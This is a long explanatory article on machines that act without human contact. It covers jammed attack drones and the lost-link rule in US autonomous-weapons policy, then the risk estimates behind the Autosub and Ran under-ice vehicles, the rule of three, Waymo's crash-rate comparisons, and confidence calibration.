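The tactical director whose order launched a Patriot missile at Nathan White's F/A-18 could in principle have aborted the missile in flight. Operators of small attack drones in Ukraine often lose the ability to abort an attack, because the other side jams the radio link before the drone reaches its target. In response, engineers on both sides have built drones that keep following the target the operator chose after the link fails.

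Drones of all kinds cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The estimate does not show how many drones struck after losing their link.

### Why the link fails close to the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the operator's transmitter are equally powerful, the noise at the drone is stronger than the commands by a factor of

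(*d*<sub>operator</sub>/*d*<sub>jammer</sub>)²

where the two distances are those from the drone to the operator and to the jammer. With the operator 5 kilometres away, the factor is 1 when the jammer is also 5 kilometres away, and 2,500 when it is 100 metres away. Real radios tolerate some noise, and hills weaken signals further, so these figures only illustrate the trend. Soldiers often put jammers on or near the vehicles they want to protect, which makes the link most likely to fail in the last seconds of the approach.

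A civil drone could circle, return or land when its signal is jammed, but none of these completes an attack, and an armed drone that turns back carries explosives towards its own side. Designers therefore made the drone fly the last part of the approach itself. Broadly, the operator marks an object in the camera picture while the link still works, and an onboard program looks for that object in each new picture and steers towards it.

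Some drones in Ukraine instead trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the operator can watch and steer until the end of the flight. The fibre limits the drone's range and can break, but it gives armies a way to counter jamming without letting the drone decide for itself.

### Following a target or choosing one

US military policy distinguishes drones that follow a target from drones that choose one. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank doesn't. A drone that follows the truck its operator marked is therefore semi-autonomous,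 and one sent to find any truck of a certain model is autonomous.

In a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, drones chose a target themselves. Jamming such a drone changes little about who makes the choice, since the operator left it to the program from the start. The demonstration is weak evidence of how the drones would perform in a war, because organisers choose the conditions of a demonstration.

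The line between following a target and choosing one is less clear in the software. Suppose the marked truck drives behind a barn, and five seconds later a truck comes out on the other side. The program has to decide whether it is the same truck. As with Hakuto-R's altitude filter, a strict test may reject the right truck, for example because it has turned and looks different from the side. A loose test may accept a truck that no human selected.

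Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies have used drones that stay locked on to a marked target during the last part of the flight. The evidence that drones in Ukraine have chosen their own targets is thinner and comes largely from manufacturers, who have an interest in making that claim. In 2023, for instance, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out autonomous strikes on a small scale.

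Hit rates need the same caution because they depend on which flights the maker counts. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough for the operator to mark a target, and 30 of those hit something. The maker can advertise a 75 percent hit rate by counting only those 40, although just 30 percent of the drones launched hit anything. Both figures include drones that may have hit something other than the target the operator marked.

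Often nobody can find out what the drone did after its signal was jammed. The video normally travels over the same kind of radio link that the enemy is jamming, and the explosion destroys whatever the drone recorded on board. The record that CERNA recommends is therefore missing for the part of the flight when the program operated without a human. Another drone may film the strike from above, but people choose which strikes to film, so the footage may not be representative.

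### How long an earlier choice lasts

An operator marks a truck for attack because, at that moment, it is a military vehicle, no civilians are close to it, and the commander wants it destroyed. If the link fails when the drone is 400 metres from the truck and flying at 20 metres per second (illustrative figures), it will take 20 seconds to arrive. A person running at 3 metres per second can cover 60 metres in that time, so a civilian who was well clear of the truck can be beside it by then.

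A simple model shows how fast such an authorisation goes stale. If relevant changes happen at random, on average once every *τ* seconds, the chance that at least one has occurred after *t* seconds is

1 − e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>

Suppose a commander will accept a 5 percent chance that the situation has changed. The drone may then continue for about 0.05 × *τ*, which depends heavily on the place:

| Place (illustrative) | Average time between relevant changes | Time until the chance of a change reaches 5% |
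|---|---|---|
| Open field | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| Country road | 10 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Busy street | 1 minute | 3 seconds |

The model's assumption that changes are unrelated to the attack makes the drone look more reliable than it is. Soldiers may surrender because they see a drone coming, so the chance of a surrender rises as the drone approaches, which is also when its link is most likely to fail.

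The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator who sees raised hands can steer the drone away, but only while the link works. Once the link is jammed, the operator can't see the target, and a program that only follows a shape can't recognise a surrender.

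The operator also serves as a check on the tracker. Suppose the program switches to a wrong object in one attack out of 50, and an operator with a working link notices nine of every ten such errors in time. In 1,000 attacks with a link, two drones would hit the wrong object. In 1,000 attacks without one, 20 would. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

Defenders of these drones can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. A shell may be in the air for half a minute, and the gunner has to accept whatever happens at the target in that time. A drone that steers towards one truck will probably kill fewer bystanders than a barrage aimed at the same road. This is a good argument for a flight of 20 seconds, but it is weaker for longer flights, because a shell lands near the place the gunner chose, whereas a drone follows the truck. In five minutes at 10 metres per second, the truck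 can travel 3 kilometres, to a village that the operator never looked at.

An operator can also be wrong from the start. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call, a correction that a drone out of contact can't receive.

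Ramos concludes that weapons that select their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians. His own case doesn't prove that a human judges better than a program, since he had every advantage and still got it wrong. He concedes that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped. His argument about the surroundings is stronger, because a child crouching on a street may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and all three can look the same in a few pixels.

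### The rule on lost links in Directive 3000.09

The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, November 2012) required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, after losing communications, select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A jammed drone could therefore continue to the marked truck but couldn't pick another target.

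Under the rule, a drone that chose new targets after losing its link needed special approval but wasn't forbidden, because the same text let designers submit weapons outside its standard categories to a senior review.

The January 2023 version no longer contains the rule, but this changed little for drones intended to choose their own targets after jamming. They still need senior approval, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only weapons with no mode meant to work autonomously.

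The change matters more for accidents. The 2012 rule specified what a drone must not do when communications fail, whether or not anyone intended it to, and a test engineer could check this directly by cutting the link. The 2023 text covers a tracker that switches to another truck only through a general duty to minimise failures and their consequences, though its definition of failure mentions jamming and degraded communications.

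| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area, and other environmental and operational limits |
| If the weapon can't stay within them | End the attack or "seek" operator input | End the attack or "obtain" operator input |
| Supervised autonomous defence exempt from senior review | Bases and vehicles with people, provided the weapon doesn't target humans | The same, plus remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, against equipment only |
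| Waiver for urgent need | Can't cover the legal review | Covers the senior review, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

Two of the policy changes could significantly affect jammed drones. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

The first change is that the 2023 wording requires a drone to "obtain" its operator's input, not just "seek" it. A drone that has sent a request over a jammed link has sought input, and a lenient designer might let it continue. Under the 2023 wording, a drone that is about to exceed its limits while its link is down must end the attack and can't treat the lack of a reply as consent.

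The other limit is geographic. For short attacks, a time limit already confines the drone, since at 20 metres per second it can travel no more than 400 metres in 20 seconds. If the drone is allowed to search or follow for ten minutes, it can travel 12 kilometres, so the commander has to specify the area separately.

The drone must know where it is to obey such a limit, but armies also jam satellite navigation. Without it, the drone may depend on inertial sensors. The small acceleration error that put its estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute puts it off by 1.8 kilometres after ten. A timer needs no outside signal, so designers who expect jamming have good reason to rely first on a time limit, and to make it short enough that it also limits how far the drone can travel.

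The directive gives no figures for either limit. Each has to be consistent with what the commander and the operator intend, which makes sense for a policy that covers both ship defences and small drones. The safeguard therefore depends on how precisely somebody has stated those intentions before launch. A commander who specifies a truck, a road and a time has set an authority limit, but if the order is only to destroy the enemy's vehicles, the drone is free to continue until its battery runs out.

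### Testing and senior review

Both versions require realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The 2023 version adds that these adversaries take practicable countermeasures. Jamming is the obvious countermeasure against a radio-controlled drone. Engineers must retest the software after changes, and officials must confirm before fielding that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour.

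The directive's 2023 text requires developmental and operational tests of AI in weapons, including checks that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. It doesn't prescribe any particular test, and in that sense NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is right to report that it doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. It also sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on them. It explains that minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

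Three senior officials must approve formal development of any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, and three must approve fielding it. Before development, they verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps attacks within the limits on time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check test results, operator training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

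Software updates make this review harder to apply. An army could buy a drone that an operator flies all the way to the target, then install a tracker, then loosen the tracker's matching so that it recovers lost targets more often. Each change is small and leaves the aircraft looking the same. The 2023 text requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, and a first review when a modification makes an ordinary weapon autonomous. Someone in the programme still has to recognise when an update meets either condition.

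Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023 the department declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A provision drafted in Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require notice of such waivers.

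For a report of October 2026, GAO surveyed ten Defense Department officials, each working on a different AI project for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI.

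The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo separate from the directive, but the directive also depends on monitoring after fielding. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### A new doctrine and an order to rewrite the policy

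In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose what to attack. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV carried their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions in current systems. The document describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

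The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

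Human monitoring, however, needs a link to the drone. If a program starts an attack while a person watches, and the enemy then jams the signal, the attack goes unmonitored, and no human chose to start it. A drone following a marked truck at least carries out a decision that a person made a few seconds earlier.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system "and take corrective action as needed". A drone with a jammed link doesn't meet that definition while the jamming lasts. The updated directive would have to forbid such drones from continuing their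 attacks, accept limits set before launch as a substitute for control, or leave the contradiction unresolved.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since then, or whether any new text would restore the rule on lost links. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that can be compared with the original.

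Definitions may prove as important as the missing rule. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with an awkward case: a program picks out a truck from surveillance pictures, an operator approves it with a click, and a drone follows the truck after the link fails. The drone is semi-autonomous on paper, but if the operator had only the program's suggestion to go on, as the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado did, a human selected the target in form only.

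The Pentagon is organising to buy and use many more drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for unmanned weapons is supposed to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Anthropic, whose AI the military uses on classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

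### What the UN talks could settle

A national policy binds only the state that wrote it. Since 2013, governments have discussed international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

In September 2026, the talks produced an agreed set of elements for a future instrument. In November, the members adopted a mandate to develop that instrument by 2028. Diplomats use "instrument" for both binding treaties and political declarations, so the term doesn't show whether the result will be law. If the negotiators meet the deadline, they will finish 15 years after the talks began, while jammers and drones in Ukraine change within months.

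The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, set out its proposals in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to prohibit those that target human beings. It would permit others under restrictions:

- they may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
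- users must limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate
- users may employ them only where civilians and civilian objects are absent
- people must be able to supervise them, and to intervene and switch them off in time

A drone out of contact can satisfy the first three if its operator chooses the place and the time limit carefully, but it can't satisfy the last. However, the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the user knows which specific target the weapon will strike. An operator who marks a truck does know, so the drone falls outside the proposed rules until its tracker moves to something else. The proposed ban on targeting people has the same gap, since it wouldn't cover a drone that keeps following a soldier its operator marked, even after he surrenders. Only the general law on surrender protects him then, and the drone can't apply it.

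The United States has opposed negotiating a new treaty and in 2021 proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States also prefers the term human "judgment", while most supporters of a treaty demand meaningful human "control". The difference matters when a drone is jammed. A person can exercise judgment over an attack before the link fails, but control, as Human Rights Watch understands it, includes the physical act of preventing harm, which the operator can no longer do once the signal is lost.

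American officials also argue that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, a claim that the June memorandum repeats. This is plausible when a drone that follows one marked vehicle replaces a barrage on the same road. The claim would be more convincing if any army published how often its trackers hit the wrong object.

Existing humanitarian law protects civilians and soldiers who surrender. But it addresses the people who plan and carry out attacks, and has no rule on how many seconds a drone may continue once those people can't see or stop it. Russia nevertheless maintains that existing law is sufficient and that states don't need a binding treaty on these weapons.

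More than 70 countries supported a new treaty in 2023, as did the ICRC, and the UN Secretary-General has called weapons that autonomously target people "morally repugnant". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, and regulates other autonomous weapons. Recent American policy is one of the better arguments for binding rules, because a routine revision removed the rule on lost links, officials can waive the senior review, and a president was able to order a rewrite within 90 days.

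Any treaty would be hard to verify. Two drones with identical bodies and cameras may differ only in whether the software waits for an operator to mark a target, and an update can quickly turn one into the other. A limit on how long a drone may continue after losing its link would be easier to check. An inspector could jam the signal on a test range and time how long the drone kept going, if the army provided the software it uses in war.

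## Autosub under the ice, and how reliability is estimated in advance

A research vehicle under an Antarctic ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier, is out of contact for most of a day, whereas jamming may cut off an attack drone for the last seconds of its flight. The research vehicle also can't surface if something breaks. The scientists who send it there have to estimate beforehand how likely it is to come back.

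Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton has built a series of these vehicles, called Autosub. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, report that the centre lost Autosub2 on 16 February 2005 under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf. The vehicle had already completed one mission there. According to the centre's *Missing in Action*, the vehicle's beacon showed the team exactly where it was, but nobody could reach it.

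A board of inquiry couldn't establish why Autosub2 was lost, because it didn't have the wreck. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, gives a loss of power and an abort command as equally likely explanations. Aborting a mission and rising to the surface is a sensible fallback in open water, where the ship can pick up the floating vehicle. If Autosub2 aborted under the ice shelf, however, this fallback may have caused the loss, because the vehicle would have risen until it hit the ice.

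The board thought the fault most likely came from manufacture or assembly (52 percent), followed by maintenance (25 percent) and design (14 percent). It also called the centre's lack of a formal procedure for assessing reliability a major management weakness.

### Asking experts about old faults

The next vehicle, Autosub3, was due to explore the sea under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Its engineers needed to estimate the chance of losing it there, but they had never lost it before. Its recorded missions, all in open water, covered about 2,180 kilometres and produced 67 faults. Brito and Griffiths (2009) explain in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* how the centre used this record to estimate the risk of loss under the ice.

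Eight experts from outside the centre read descriptions of 63 of the faults. For each fault, they gave the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The centre's own staff rated the other four faults. The outside experts answered a questionnaire separately, whereas those in the Autosub2 inquiry had met and agreed on a single figure. Griffiths and Trembanis thought that meeting to agree on a figure could lead to groupthink.

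On average, the eight experts put the chance that a fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle at about 2 percent in open water and 26 percent under an ice shelf. One of the worst faults was a line that came out, wrapped around the propulsion motor and jammed it. Even the more optimistic experts estimated a 98 percent chance of losing the vehicle if this happened under an ice shelf. The pessimists estimated an 84 percent chance of loss there for a network failure that had made Autosub3 abort a mission and surface.

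Autosub3 later had an accident in open water, where a lost vehicle can sometimes be recovered. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*, a faulty navigation sensor sent it the wrong way in the Celtic Sea, and it hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. Another ship recovered it a few weeks later.

The experts disagreed widely. For ice shelves, one expert's ratings averaged 7 percent and another's 39 percent, although both had read the same descriptions. Brito and Griffiths therefore separated the experts into an optimistic and a pessimistic group and averaged the ratings within each. This shows the disagreement better than a single average would, but the lower end of each ice-shelf estimate depended on only two experts.

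Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, acknowledge that such assessments depend as much on subjective judgment as on statistics. The alternative was to rely on a worse judgment, that the vehicle would be as reliable under the ice as in open water.

### From faults to a survival curve

Medical researchers use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate what share of patients survive for a given time. The estimate falls each time a patient dies. For Autosub3, distance took the place of time, but an ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve would have stayed at 100 percent because nobody had lost the vehicle. The centre therefore counted each fault as a fraction of a loss:

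*S*(*r*) = ∏ (1 − *P*<sub>i</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *S*(*r*) is the probability of surviving to distance *r*, and the product covers every fault that occurred before that distance. *P*<sub>i</sub> is the experts' probability that fault *i* would lead to loss, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of missions that reached at least the distance where fault *i* occurred. Suppose 20 missions reached 10 kilometres, and one of them had a fault there that the experts gave a 40 percent chance of leading to loss. The survival probability is then multiplied by 1 − 0.4/20, or 0.98, at that distance.

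The optimists' curve for an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres, but by only 2 in the next 70. The chance of reaching 100 kilometres, for a vehicle that has already reached 30, is therefore

*S*(100)/*S*(30) = 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.98

So the team could remove much of the risk with a trial run in open water, where the ship could follow the vehicle and recover it if a fault appeared. Once the vehicle passed, it could go under the ice.

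A trial run helps only because faults become rarer with distance. If the rate of faults were constant, a vehicle that had just run 30 kilometres would be no more likely to survive the next 70 than a fresh one. The crew must also keep the vehicle closed after the trial, since opening it could introduce new faults.

The centre's director set the highest risk of loss he would accept for each of four plans. The estimates, before any trial run, were far higher:

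| Plan | Acceptable risk | Estimated risk, optimists to pessimists | Trial distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum programme, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum programme, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full programme, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full programme, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

At Autosub3's usual speed of 1.7 metres per second, 28 kilometres takes about four and a half hours and 48 kilometres nearly eight. The trial run accounted for only part of the reduction in risk. The engineers had redesigned a faulty actuator, so they removed from the record the faults of the mission it had spoiled. They also assumed that the vehicle would complete ten short test missions without a fault. Removing a fault from the record assumes that the repair works and causes no new trouble. Autosub3's history gave some reason to doubt this, since a newly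 designed actuator had overheated on its first use and left the vehicle circling for most of a mission.

### Under Pine Island Glacier

In January 2009, the team ran a 37.5-kilometre test in open water. The first three missions under the glacier went as planned. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in, but it still found its way back to the meeting point with a damaged nose. The centre's experts put the chance of losing the vehicle in such an incident at 58 percent.

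The same mission had discovered a ridge on the seabed some 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to map it. Brito and Griffiths added the new faults to the record and fitted a smooth curve to it, a Weibull curve:

*S*(*r*) = exp(−(*r*/3,055)<sup>0.5716</sup>)

Because the exponent, 0.5716, is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels. The estimated risk was about 5 percent for each mission and 9 percent for the two together, assuming 100 kilometres under the ice and 48 kilometres of monitoring. The director approved both missions.

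The curve gives 5 percent only if the 100 kilometres include the 48 monitored ones. If the vehicle travels 48 kilometres under observation and then 100 under the ice, the same curve gives about 8 percent per mission and 15 percent for two. The director might have accepted those figures too, but they show how much an estimate can depend on how distance is measured.

Both missions succeeded, and Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the ice during the campaign. Brito and Griffiths attribute this to the vehicle's good reliability. But a vehicle with a 20 percent risk of loss would survive such a campaign four times out of five, and one with a 50 percent risk would survive it half the time, so we can't tell from one success whether Autosub3's risk was closer to 20 or 50 percent. The vehicle also survived a collision that the experts thought more likely than not to cause its loss.

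### Ran and the rule of three

The University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran had a much longer record. It was seven metres long and followed a programmed route under the ice, sometimes for more than 24 hours without communication. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how the team started each series of dives near the seabed and outside the ice, then moved closer to the ice as they learned more.

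In early 2024, Ran failed to appear at its meeting point after a dive under the Dotson Ice Shelf. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research programme that used Ran's data, dates the loss to the first weekend of February, though the university later gave January. The ship's crew searched with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones but found nothing, and the cause remains unknown. Anna Wåhlin, who led the expedition, said, "Experience from over 40 missions below ice gave us confidence" (National Oceanography Centre, 2024).

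How much confidence do 40 safe returns justify? If each mission has the same probability *p* of ending in a loss, and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* safe returns in a row is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a good record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

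*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the risk of loss per mission is about 3 divided by the number of missions completed without a loss. After 40 such missions, the bound is 7.5 percent (7.2 without the approximation). A vehicle with a 5 percent risk on every dive would have a 13 percent chance of completing 40 of them. Ran's record was therefore compatible with a risk that would make its loss quite likely within another 20 dives.

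Autosub2 had returned from under the Fimbulisen once, so the approximation gives 3/1, which isn't a probability. The exact upper bound on the probability of loss is 95 percent, so that one return gave almost no information about the risk.

The rule also assumes that past missions resemble the next one. Ran's missions varied in risk because its team made them harder in stages and took it to ice shelves whose undersides nobody had seen. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says that Ran II, due for delivery in the winter of 2026–27, will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. Those changes may well make it safer, but nobody can estimate by how much from Ran's safe returns.

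### 275 million miles and three billion hours

The same rule produces the best-known figure in the debate over driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so with no deaths at all the cars would need

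3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

This is the most favourable case. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the distance rises to 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, rather than just set an upper limit on it, developers would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A large fleet can cover these distances sooner than a hundred cars, but developers update the software during that time. Miles driven with an old version count towards the new one only if there is good reason to think the two behave alike.

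Somebody must also decide what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and killed a man. This crash would count as a failure if the rule covered every fatal crash involving a robotaxi, but probably not if it covered only crashes the robotaxi could have prevented.

Aviation has a stricter target: a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 342 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates.

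Running two programs written by separate teams does not solve the problem because, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, testers would have to verify that the programs fail independently, and that also takes an impossible amount of testing. If the failures were independent and each program failed about once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, which is the target. Testing each program to the 32,000-hour level would take about 11 years on one computer, or a few days on a thousand. But if just 1 percent of one program's failures also affected the other, the two would fail together more than 300 times as often as the target allows.

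Experimental evidence suggests that separately written programs don't fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to programmers who worked separately and wrote 27 versions. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different people find the same parts of a problem hard.

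Engineers can avoid some of this testing with proofs about a simple back-up controller, like those for Auto GCAS, as long as the model behind the proof is right. They can also count events more common than deaths, such as injuries, because data on them accumulates much faster. A car that is safer than a human driver should have fewer injuries too.

### Waymo's crash rates

Kusano and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the federal regulator. For human drivers, they used records of crashes involving the same kinds of vehicle, on the same kinds of road, in the places where Waymo operates. People never report some injury crashes to the police, so the human benchmark included an estimate of those.

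Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries than the benchmark, and significantly fewer in which an airbag opened. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent. Waymo repeats the comparison as its fleet drives further. For 127 million miles up to September 2025, it reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

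Waymo employees wrote the study, and the size of the reduction depends on how they built the benchmark. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that police records show two injury crashes per million miles, and the researchers raise this to three to allow for unreported crashes. If Waymo's rate is 0.6, it is 80 percent lower than the benchmark with the correction and 70 percent lower without it. Only a very large error in the correction would reverse the result. Outsiders can also check Waymo's crash reports, though they depend on the company for the mileage.

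Critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without modern brakes. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly answered this by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had two bodily injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. Its rate of bodily injury claims was still 90 percent lower when compared only with human drivers in recent models. No similar comparison excludes drunk drivers, and a regulator may reasonably ask whether a robotaxi should have to be safer than a sober, attentive driver.

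Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, has long warned that it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths. This holds for the 56.7-million-mile study, because at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over that distance and have a 54 percent chance of none. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but a rare error at high speed could kill several people without much effect on the injury rate.

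Waymo's remote staff can't brake or steer, so the crash figures measure how well the cars do alone when a decision is due within a second or two. The figures are much less informative about slower decisions, such as whether to pass a stopped school bus, because a person may have helped or given the wrong answer.

### What an average hides

Suppose that a robot makes 1 percent of its decisions with no operator to correct it, and that 5 percent of those fail. Suppose also that it is 99.9 percent reliable overall. Failures in decisions made alone then amount to

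0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05 percent of all its decisions. The total failure rate is 0.1 percent, so they make up half of all failures. When the operator is available, the robot fails about once in 2,000 decisions. Alone, it fails once in 20. (These figures are illustrative.) A buyer who sees only the 99.9 percent would have no reason to suspect this.

More ordinary operation will not reveal the problem quickly either. To show by the rule of three that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 decisions when alone, testers need 3,000 decisions made alone without a failure. If the robot is alone for only one decision in 100, they need about 300,000 decisions in total. Autosub3's open-water kilometres had a similar weakness, so the centre asked experts to rate each fault again for missions under the ice.

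Testers can save time by creating the rare situation on purpose. They can cut the radio link 3,000 times, at different places and moments, and count the failures separately. If *a* is the share of decisions the robot makes alone, the overall failure rate is

*f* = *a* × *f*<sub>alone</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *f*<sub>supervised</sub>

Once testers know the two rates, they can work out the total for any share. This is useful because the share varies from place to place. A drone that loses its link on 1 percent of flights over farmland may lose it on 20 percent in the mountains.

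Deliberate tests can still be too easy, because switching off a transmitter in clear weather leaves the rest of the flight normal. A storm that breaks a real link may also shake the aircraft and obscure its camera's view. Developers therefore need to record the other conditions present when real links failed and recreate them together in tests.

### Confidence that matches the results

All these estimates are made before the robot sets out. Once it is alone, it can also try to judge whether its program can handle the current situation, and start its fallback if not.

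Many programs attach a confidence to each answer, such as a 90 percent chance that an object is a pedestrian. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the results, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence are right:

*P*(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Neural networks are often overconfident. Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A network produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant *T* before this conversion. Developers choose *T* so that confidence matches accuracy on examples they have set aside. If there are only two possible answers and their scores are 3 points apart, the network gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 95 percent. With *T* = 2,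 this falls to 82 percent.

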